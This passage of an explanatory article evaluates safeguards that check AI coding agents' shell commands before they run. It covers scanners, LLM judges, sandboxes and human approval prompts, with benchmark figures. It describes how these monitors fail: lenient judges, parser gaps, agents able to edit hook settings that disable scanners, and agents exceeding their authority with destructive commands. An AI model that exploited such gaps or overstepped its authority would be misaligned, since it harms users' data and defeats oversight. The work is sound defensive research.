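In the default mode, CARE treats unfamiliar programs much like a deny list does, letting them run unless something else about the command looks suspicious. The auto mode has the widest borderline band, but it would let the `trap` command run without review.

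#### Findings that skip the judge

No single score can put a command over the default limit of 0.35, because a full score for meaning, path or pattern adds only 0.30 to the total. For example, `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519` prints a private key, but if no pattern rule matches, its total is 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.255. A judge that misclassified the command as routine troubleshooting could expose the key.

CARE therefore denies a borderline command without consulting the judge if it has any of these strong findings:

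- a rule from ATT&CK or GTFOBins matches with high confidence, as described earlier
- the command touches a secret file or writes to a protected system path
- the meaning score is at least 0.70 and the class is a high-risk one, such as destruction or persistence

This makes the verdict repeatable and saves the time of a model call. But some false alarms, such as the one for `systemctl status nginx` mentioned earlier, never reach the reviewer that could correct them.

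### A language model as the second reviewer

CARE's judge is a general coding model told to act as a strict security analyst. It receives the command, the total score, the kinds of evidence that contributed to the score and the names of any matching rules. It must answer SAFE or DANGEROUS, and it is told to choose DANGEROUS when in doubt. If the answer is unreadable, CARE denies the command.

With the judge switched off, CARE blocks everything in the borderline band. The judge can therefore only release commands, like the classifier behind Google's loose rules. It corrected a false alarm in the `rsync` example, but in the `trap` example it only kept a block that CARE would have applied anyway. The `trap` example is also weak evidence that the judge can recognise persistence, because the script's path contains T1546.005, the ATT&CK number for this use of `trap`, and the judge may have relied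 on that label.

The judge also lacks context. `bash test.sh` would score 0.18 because `bash` starts other commands, so CARE would send the command to the judge. But CARE doesn't pass on the contents of `test.sh`, so the judge has to decide from little more than a file name.

The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode has more information because it reads the user's messages and the agent's earlier tool calls. If the agent wrote `test.sh` earlier in the session, the reviewer can read the script in that call, and Anthropic instructs it to judge what the script does instead of the command that starts it. Anthropic has since begun showing the reviewer the repository's current Git status before commands such as `git reset --hard`, according to its August 2026 announcement. The reviewer can then tell whether there is uncommitted work to lose.

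This reviewer works in two stages. A quick filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' work:

| Stage | Harmless actions blocked (of 10,000) | Dangerous actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

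The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. The 17% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 dangerous actions. Access to the conversation helps the reviewer recognise actions the user wants, but it can also lead the reviewer to infer consent that the user didn't give. This happened in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, even though the reviewer had recognised the danger. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to a forced upload that overwrites the project's history.

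After a block, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision goes to a person. If nobody is present, Claude Code ends the session.

### What a person knows, and how habit gets in the way

A person can know things that neither the command nor the conversation contains, such as that `build` holds the only copy of last week's results. People also notice when a request doesn't fit the task. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't match the task, and 76.6% said they checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain more rights.

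In the same survey, only 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher because people were reporting on themselves.

Psychologists use the term habituation when people respond less to a signal the more often they see it. The study with 1,053 paid testers found the same decline within a single session. A related pattern appears in code review, where people have more time to think. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so a general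 increase in leniency doesn't explain the rise. Reviewing code is a different task from approving a command, but in both, people are tempted to approve work without checking it closely because earlier work has usually been fine.

Users also need enough information in the approval prompt to make an informed decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found 31 in which the prompt gave the user too little information. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains, and even a careful reader can't tell what that is from the command alone.

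People seem to pay more attention when the question is about something they can judge. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Plans and commands differ in many ways, so the wording of prompts may explain only part of the gap. Still, a scanner would probably get better answers if it prompted users rarely and described what the command would do. For example, "This deletes your whole home folder, /Users/ana" is much harder to approve by reflex than `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`.

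### Limiting effects with a sandbox

When a command runs in a sandbox, the operating system checks each attempt to open a file or a network connection and refuses those outside the permitted area, so the sandbox doesn't need to predict what the command will do. These limits apply to every process in the sandbox, including those that a script or a test starts later. If `bash test.sh` tries to delete the home folder, the sandbox blocks the deletion of files outside the project, even though the command text checked by the scanner contains only a harmless file name.

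NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, considers three limits mandatory:

| Limit | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Network connections only to approved destinations | Reverse shells and uploads of stolen data |
| No writes outside the project folder | Changes to start-up files such as `~/.zshrc`, and programs planted in the user's folders |
| No changes to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are | Planted hooks and instructions that take effect later |

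If the agent was working in a project folder, the write limit would also have stopped both home-folder deletions described earlier, whether the command contained `~`, `~/` or a variable with the wrong value.

The limit on configuration files applies even inside the project, because hooks often run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a scanner is attached through a hook, so an agent that could edit the hook settings might be able to switch it off. NVIDIA recommends that only the user be able to change such files, by hand, and that the agent's software not offer the user an option to approve changes by the agent.

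For everything else, NVIDIA suggests four tiers. An organisation first blocks access to critical files outside the project, and neither users nor their settings can override the block. The agent may then read and write freely in the project, apart from configuration files. Specific exceptions cover known needs, such as reading one SSH key for one service. A person must approve any other action each time, because one approval covering all later requests would defeat the purpose. Since most ordinary work stays inside the project, the user should see few of these prompts.

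NVIDIA also recommends, as optional measures, blocking reads outside the project and keeping secrets out of the agent's environment. Without them, an agent can still send a private key to the model's provider by printing it, because the network limit has to allow traffic to the provider.

NVIDIA believes these restrictions should make command-level blocks redundant, except as a backup for a badly configured sandbox. This view is convincing for damage outside the project, but much less so for damage inside it.

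### What the sandbox leaves open

A sandbox permits changes inside the project, including destructive ones such as `git reset --hard`. An agent can also read a `.env` file in the project and send its contents to an approved destination. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 42% of the cases that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack affected something outside the project. Most stayed inside it, where a typical sandbox permits changes.

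A strict sandbox also interferes with legitimate work. Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked tests, builds and access to graphics processors. The agent's software may then offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and users who see this offer often may turn the sandbox off altogether.

One way to protect project files is to make changes reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. The agent sees its changes as if they had already been applied. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed and lets it return to an earlier state. At the end, the user sees which files the agent created, changed, renamed or deleted, and can reject all the changes. This addresses the problem with `python3 setup.py`, because the user reviews what the script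 did instead of guessing from its name.

In 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes appeared to fit the task, but YoloFS still held them for the user's review. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before a process opens a sensitive file, and names the file regardless of which command led to it. YoloFS doesn't cover remote databases or cloud servers, where a rule against `DROP TABLE` or `terminate-instances` may still be the last check before data or servers are lost.

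### Running the plan that was checked

Most scanners interpret a command and then hand its original text to a shell, which interprets it again. If the two interpretations differ, the scanner's verdict can be wrong. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested eight production coding agents and found that all eight agents' checkers allowed some commands whose effects broke the policy.

Li's proposed remedy, ShellPlan, removes the second interpretation. It translates a command once into a structured plan, checks the plan, and then starts the listed programs directly through the operating system. No shell receives the text. Take this command, which looks for open tasks in a project's notes:

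```
grep "to do" notes/*.txt
```

ShellPlan replaces the `*` with the matching file names itself. It checks the complete list of words and passes that same list to `grep`.

For 20 common utilities, ShellPlan also specifies which options and operands it accepts, which works like an allow list for each program's arguments. It checks the arguments before the plan starts and again after filling in variables and file names. It refers anything it can't interpret to a person, and it never loosens the sandbox for commands it approves.

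ShellPlan's main drawback is that it supports only part of the shell language. It doesn't accept `~`, for example, or `cd`, which agents use constantly. In recorded sessions from one agent, OpenHands, every command began with `cd`, so ShellPlan could not approve any of the 108 steps that only read files. In another collection of recorded sessions, it approved 343 of 456 such steps.

Capable models usually adapted by writing the command differently. In Li's benchmark, where nobody could approve anything, six leading models completed all 36 standard development tasks with or without ShellPlan. Four smaller models completed only 18 of 40 harmless tasks, down from 33. That benchmark included tasks that deliberately asked for unsupported syntax, so ordinary work might suffer less.

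ShellPlan also has to reproduce the shell's behaviour correctly, which is difficult. Li's audits of two earlier versions found 14 security faults. The tested version still printed the wrong output for one harmless command because it connected an embedded command to the wrong input.

Li proves that ShellPlan starts only the programs in the approved plan, but those programs may start others. Li also proves limits on which files the 20 specified utilities can write, assuming they follow their specifications. No such proof covers `npm test`, because `npm` runs whatever the project defines as its tests. ShellPlan can guarantee that the operating system receives exactly the words `npm` and `test`, but only a sandbox can limit what the tests do.

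## How well do scanners perform in tests?

Liu and colleagues tested CARE, a plain list of regexes, a larger rule system and several language models on the same commands. The results give some idea of how much parsing, path checks and a judge improve on patterns alone. CARE did best in the main test but not in some of the others.

### The main test

The main test has 220 dangerous and 329 harmless commands:

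| Source | Label | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Red Team | Dangerous | 137 |
| RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of attack tasks for coding agents | Dangerous | 71 |
| Well-known attacks that Liu and colleagues added | Dangerous | 12 |
| NL2Bash, a public collection of Bash commands with English descriptions | Harmless | 299 |
| Everyday developer commands that Liu and colleagues added | Harmless | 30 |

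These 549 commands come from a pool of 1,862. Liu and colleagues used the other 1,313 to choose CARE's weights and thresholds, and they kept closely related commands on the same side of the split.

| Checker | Detection rate | False-positive rate | F1 | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regex rules | 17.27% | 0% | 29.46% | 0.01 ms |
| Four-layer rule system | 57.27% | 0.30% | 72.62% | 0.02 ms |
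| Always-on judge | 67.27% | 11.25% | 73.09% | 45.90 ms |
| Granite Guardian | 82.27% | 45.90% | 65.58% | 17.25 ms |
| CARE without its judge | 75.91% | 1.82% | 84.99% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE | 75.91% | 0.91% | 85.64% | 2.32 ms |

The regex list caught 38 of the 220 dangerous commands and flagged nothing harmless. The four-layer system, which Liu and colleagues rebuilt from a published defence for the agent OpenClaw, caught 126, with one false alarm. It also uses fixed rules and is almost as fast, so the narrow coverage of the regex list's 22 rules explains much of its poor result.

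The always-on judge is the same language model that CARE calls, but it reviews every command. It caught fewer dangerous commands than CARE and flagged 37 harmless ones. Granite Guardian is a small IBM model for recognising unsafe content and was not built for shell commands. It caught the most, but it also flagged nearly half of the harmless commands.

CARE's own judge made little difference here. Of 117 borderline commands, 94 skipped the judge because their findings were strong enough. The judge kept the block on 20 of the remaining 23 and released three, all harmless `rsync` copies. This cut false alarms from six to three, but a difference that small could easily be chance (p = 0.25).

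The judge matters more for speed. On a server with four H100 GPUs, which are expensive data-centre processors, half of CARE's checks took no more than 0.24 ms, but the slowest 1% took about 50 ms or longer. A developer who uses a judge over the internet will wait longer. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) measured a median of 1.3 seconds for one such judge.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the scanners interfered with 300 ordinary shell tasks. With up to five turns per task, the agent solved 65.33% both with CARE and with no scanner. With Granite Guardian, it solved 49.33%, after 529 refusals.

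### Results for each kind of danger

The overall detection rates hide large differences between families of commands:

| Family | Commands | 22 regex rules | Always-on judge | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | 26 | 50.0% | 84.6% | 88.5% |
| Workspace escape (reaching outside the project) | 80 | 1.2% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
| Credentials | 38 | 34.2% | 65.8% | 92.1% |
| Download and execution | 5 | 40.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
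| Persistence | 24 | 4.2% | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Permissions | 34 | 17.6% | 64.7% | 70.6% |
| Resource abuse | 13 | 15.4% | 92.3% | 100% |

The regex list caught half of the destructive commands but only one of the 24 that set up persistence. This fits the earlier observation that deletion commands often have telltale flags while persistence commands look like ordinary work. But Liu and colleagues wrote the list mainly for destruction and data theft, so it may have had no rules for most kinds of persistence.

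Some of these groups are very small. The regex list's 40% for downloaded code comes from two commands out of five, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 77%. Even for destruction, where the list scored 50%, the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 68%. Liu and colleagues also describe the family labels as approximate. The table supports the conclusion that performance is much better on destruction than on persistence, but not a close ranking of the other families.

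CARE missed 53 dangerous commands, 30 of which were workspace escapes. The always-on judge caught 23 of the 24 persistence commands, compared with 18 for CARE.

### What each part of CARE contributes

Liu and colleagues removed one kind of evidence at a time from CARE, with the judge switched off:

| Removed | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.91% | 1.82% |
| Meaning of the command head | 42.27% | 1.82% |
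| Path checks | 52.73% | 1.52% |
| All 139 pattern rules | 60.91% | 0.30% |
| Structure | 73.18% | 1.82% |
| Only the 92 ATT&CK rules | 68.18% | 0.30% |
| Only the 31 GTFOBins rules | 75.45% | 1.82% |
| Only the 16 handwritten rules | 69.09% | 1.82% |

Looking up the command head matters most, followed by checking the paths. Without pattern rules, CARE still caught 134 of the 220 dangerous commands, more than the four-layer rule system did.

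Removing the ATT&CK rules eliminated 17 detections and reduced false alarms from six to one, as mentioned earlier. The 16 handwritten rules were more efficient, since removing them eliminated 15 detections without preventing any false alarms. CARE gives these rules the lowest weight, but they probably detect threats that no other rule covers.

The results also depend heavily on the limit below which CARE allows a command. Lowering it from 0.15 to 0.10 raised the detection rate from 75.91% to 96.82%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 1.82% to 23.10%. At the lower limit, CARE flagged 46 more dangerous commands and 70 more harmless ones.

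Most of these commands probably start with a program that isn't on CARE's list. Such a command scores 0.105 if nothing else about it looks suspicious, which is between the two limits. Network transfers score 0.12, also between the limits, but they probably account for few of the misses. Giving more weight to meaning lifts network transfers over the limit but not unlisted programs, and that change caught only one more dangerous command. If this is right, adding programs to the list could fix many of CARE's misses without flagging everything unfamiliar.

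### Commands from other sources

Three further tests each combined dangerous commands from other sources with an equal number of harmless ones. Liu and colleagues published F1 scores and false-positive rates for these tests. The detection rates below for GTFOBins and Exploit-DB follow from those figures.

| Dangerous commands | Measure | 22 regex rules | CARE without its judge | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
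| GTFOBins (69) | Detection | 34.8% | 59.4% | 59.4% |
| | False positives | 0% | 15.94% | 13.04% |
| Exploit-DB (123) | Detection | 69.9% | 56.1% | 53.7% |
| | False positives | 1.63% | 8.94% | 8.13% |
| Rewritten to avoid detection (250) | Detection | 39.2% | 91.6% | 90.8% |
| | False positives | 0.40% | 13.20% | 11.60% |

On Exploit-DB, an archive of published demonstrations of software flaws, the 22 regexes beat CARE on both measures, with an F1 of 81.52% against 66.33%. Liu and colleagues explain that these demonstrations contain stereotyped destructive phrases, which a keyword match finds without context. A team that replaces a simple list with a more elaborate scanner may therefore lose some detections, and would do better to run both at first.

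The regex list detected only 39.2% of the rewritten commands. CARE detected far more by first putting each command into a standard form. The exact gain is less certain, because CARE's F1 scores on this set imply a detection rate of about 89%, slightly below its published rates.

CARE's false-positive rate was 8% to 16% in these tests, far above the main test's 0.91%. The harmless commands were a different selection from NL2Bash. Of the 547 available, 170 contain something that looks dangerous, such as `find /tmp -name "*.tmp" | xargs rm`, which deletes temporary files. Agents routinely write commands like this, so the main test may well understate how often CARE raises false alarms in real use.

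### Attacks written by the judge's own model

Liu and colleagues then had the language model Qwen3-Coder-30B write 600 commands for attack tasks, and ran each one in a sandbox. They measured "realised harm", the share of commands that a checker allowed and that ran successfully.

| Checker | Commands refused | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 74.83% |
| 22 regex rules | 8.17% | 72.67% |
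| Four-layer rule system | 31.67% | 55.50% |
| CARE without its judge | 54.00% | 37.33% |
| CARE | 38.67% | 52.50% |
| Granite Guardian | 71.83% | 26.33% |

The regex list made almost no difference, and switching on CARE's judge made CARE worse. The judge can only release commands, and these figures imply that it released 92, 91 of which then ran successfully.

The judge is also Qwen3-Coder-30B. Liu and colleagues suspect that it was too lenient because the commands were phrased the way it would phrase them. They didn't test a judge from another model family, so this remains a guess. The always-on judge uses the same model and had a similar rate of realised harm, 51.33%.

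This measure counts a command as harmful if it runs without failing, whether or not it damages anything. It also misses some real attacks, which would have failed in the sandbox because it blocked connections to other machines. The comparison between checkers is still fair, because every checker was tested on the same 600 commands.

### What 10,000 commands would look like

As the invented example near the beginning showed, precision drops sharply when dangerous commands are rare. According to *Command-line Risk Classification using Transformer-based Neural Architectures* (2024), they are rare even in the work of operators who maintain remote systems. If *p* is the share of commands that are dangerous, the precision is:

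precision = *p* × detection rate / (*p* × detection rate + (1 − *p*) × false-positive rate)

Liu and colleagues use 10,000 commands, of which 1% are dangerous, as an illustration. The table extends their example to other checkers:

| Checker | Dangerous commands stopped (of 100) | Missed | Harmless commands blocked (of 9,900) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 regex rules | 17 | 83 | 0 | 100% |
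| CARE without its judge | 76 | 24 | 180 | 30% |
| CARE | 76 | 24 | 90 | 46% |
| CARE, with the 8.13% false-positive rate from the Exploit-DB test | 76 | 24 | 805 | 9% |
| Granite Guardian | 82 | 18 | 4,544 | 2% |

If one command in a hundred were dangerous, more than half of CARE's blocks would be mistakes, even in its best case. That rate is probably far too high for ordinary development work. At one in a thousand, 10,000 commands would include ten dangerous ones. CARE would block about eight of those and 91 harmless commands, so only about 8% of its blocks would be correct.

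The regex list's perfect precision doesn't rule out occasional false alarms. If its true false-positive rate were 0.9%, it would still produce no false alarms on 329 harmless commands about one time in twenty. The same list did flag harmless commands in the Exploit-DB test.

#### If a person decides the borderline cases

These detection rates also assume that CARE, or its judge, blocks the borderline commands. CARE without its judge flagged only six harmless commands, so at least 111 of its 117 borderline commands were dangerous. It denied at most 56 of the 220 dangerous commands outright, or about a quarter.

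If a scanner asked a person about the rest, its protection would depend on the person's answers. The paid testers in the study mentioned earlier refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. If users did no better than those testers, CARE's detection rate would drop from 76% to about 32%. Users might well do better if the scanner rarely interrupted them, but counting every question as a detection will overstate the protection.

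### Who wrote the rules and the test

Yang independently found a similar weakness in a list of 50 regexes, which missed 88.4% of the actions that should have been blocked, though it flagged none of the harmless ones. The test has 300 scenarios, which include file operations and network requests as well as shell commands.

AgentTrust, Yang's own scanner, also consists mostly of patterns and fixed rules, but it has far more of them. Without a judge, it missed 5.4% of the actions that should be blocked and flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones. But Yang developed AgentTrust's rules with these same 300 scenarios and wrote the list of 50 to represent a trivial defence, so the gap between 88% and 5% partly reflects how well each list fits this test.

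A second set of 630 scenarios only partly fixes this. Whenever a scenario revealed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. Yang discloses this and doesn't claim that the resulting 96.7% accuracy was measured on unseen commands.

CARE's evaluation has a milder form of the same problem. Liu and colleagues kept the test commands out of the tuning, but they wrote the regex baseline themselves, with 22 rules against CARE's 139, and built their own versions of two other rule systems. A competitor might have written stronger regex rules. CARE's rules also overlap with the test commands, as mentioned earlier, because most of the rules and most of the dangerous commands come from ATT&CK. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that overlap is possible and give it as a reason for the three tests on other sources, where CARE does less well overall.

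In a test of 65 dangerous Bash commands, CARE's parser failed on 11%. Liu and colleagues say CARE did not silently miss these commands, because it denies an unreadable command if it contains a high-risk word. But CARE also missed 11% of the 65 commands, which suggests that the missed commands were the ones it couldn't parse.

The paper is a preprint. *CARE and Pre-Execution Command Verification* (2026), a blog post, reports that the ISSRE 2026 conference has accepted the paper, but reviewers don't normally repeat experiments. CARE doesn't seem to have been tested independently yet, and comparable figures don't seem to exist for goose or Destructive Command Guard. Liu and colleagues have published CARE's code, rules and test commands, so anyone could run the other two scanners on the same 549 commands.

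#### Other judges

Some language models can judge commands well, even though one did poorly in another test. *aegish*, a prototype Linux shell, sends commands to a language model before running them. Its developers tried nine models on 676 dangerous commands from GTFOBins and 496 harmless ones. Eight models blocked between 88% and 98% of the dangerous commands, and none of the nine blocked more than 3.2% of the harmless ones.

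These results probably overstate the models' ability. The models received a list of dangers that closely matches GTFOBins's contents, and the test didn't count warnings about harmless commands as mistakes. Larger models weren't reliably better. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the larger Claude Opus 4.6, partly because Opus's safety filters sometimes returned an empty answer, which counted as a miss.

Like the classifier in goose, but unlike CARE's judge, AgentTrust's optional judge can only make a verdict stricter. On the 300 scenarios, it reduced the share of missed actions from 5.4% to 0.8% but raised the false-positive rate from 2.3% to 9.0%.

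### Real actions instead of isolated commands

The dangerous commands in CARE's main test all imitate attackers, and each appears on its own. None comes from an agent that made a mistake in ordinary work, so the results are weak evidence about accidents such as the one with `rm -rf "$target"`.

Anthropic's test of its auto mode reviewer, described earlier, is closer to actual use because it drew on employees' real sessions. The reviewer missed 17% of the dangerous actions, but the test included only 52.

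A later stress test of the same product found much worse performance. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, on besthub.dev, reports that the test used 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, how many objects an action affected. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81%) and blocked 19.8% of the legitimate ones. Part of the difference between the two tests comes from edits inside the project, which auto mode allows without consulting the reviewer, but the miss rate was still 70.3% for the kinds of action that the reviewer does check. The exact figures are less certain than the general finding that a checker's miss rate can change greatly with the choice of test cases, because the article is a second-hand summary and a language model did the first round of grading.

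### Signature rules in a larger detection system

Rules that search logs face the same arithmetic on a larger scale. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company with 200 people, about 415,000 logged events a day and 26 types of attack, then compared several ways of finding the attacks:

| Method | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within ten false alarms a day |
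|---|---|---|---|
| 29 signature patterns, one event at a time | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Rules that also use context, such as device lists and counts over time | 69% | 4,310 | 0% |
| The same rules with exceptions for routine activity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
| Tuned rules and behaviour baselines, with the evidence combined for each person or device | 63% | 11 | 63% |
| The same, with evidence also passed between linked people and devices | 71% | 19 | 71% |

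The signature patterns found the largest share of attacks, but they also raised about 1.1 false alarms for every 100 events, close to CARE's rate of 0.91%. These false alarms hid the real attacks among thousands of alerts. An analyst who could tolerate only ten false alarms a day would have found no attacks with these patterns.

Most of the difference came from exceptions. The system used 12 hours of normal activity to identify rules that kept matching harmless behaviour by particular people or machines, then silenced those matches. This cut false alarms by almost 99% but lowered the detection rate by nine percentage points. A scanner could do something similar with the commands that a project runs every day, but it would have to learn the full command and its target, because a general exception for `rm -rf` would silence the most important alert.

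Canale's figures come from one author's simulation with unusually complete logs. On real logs, the same methods found almost nothing within the limit. The figures also count attacks spread over many events, which an analyst reads about afterwards, so Canale's 73% can't be compared directly with the 17% for CARE's regex baseline.

Canale's most relevant finding for scanners is that its rules missed most attacks of new types. Canale tuned the rules when only 16 attack types existed and wrote the other ten afterwards. The tuned rules found 85% of the attacks of the familiar types but only 22% of the new ones. When evidence was combined across linked people and devices, the detection rate still fell from 97% for familiar types to 30% for new ones.

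CARE's main test separates similar commands but doesn't hold back whole kinds of danger, so it can't show whether CARE's performance would drop comparably. The closest to such a test is the GTFOBins one, in which Liu and colleagues used only programs they had set aside when writing the rules. CARE caught 41 of the 69 commands in that test.
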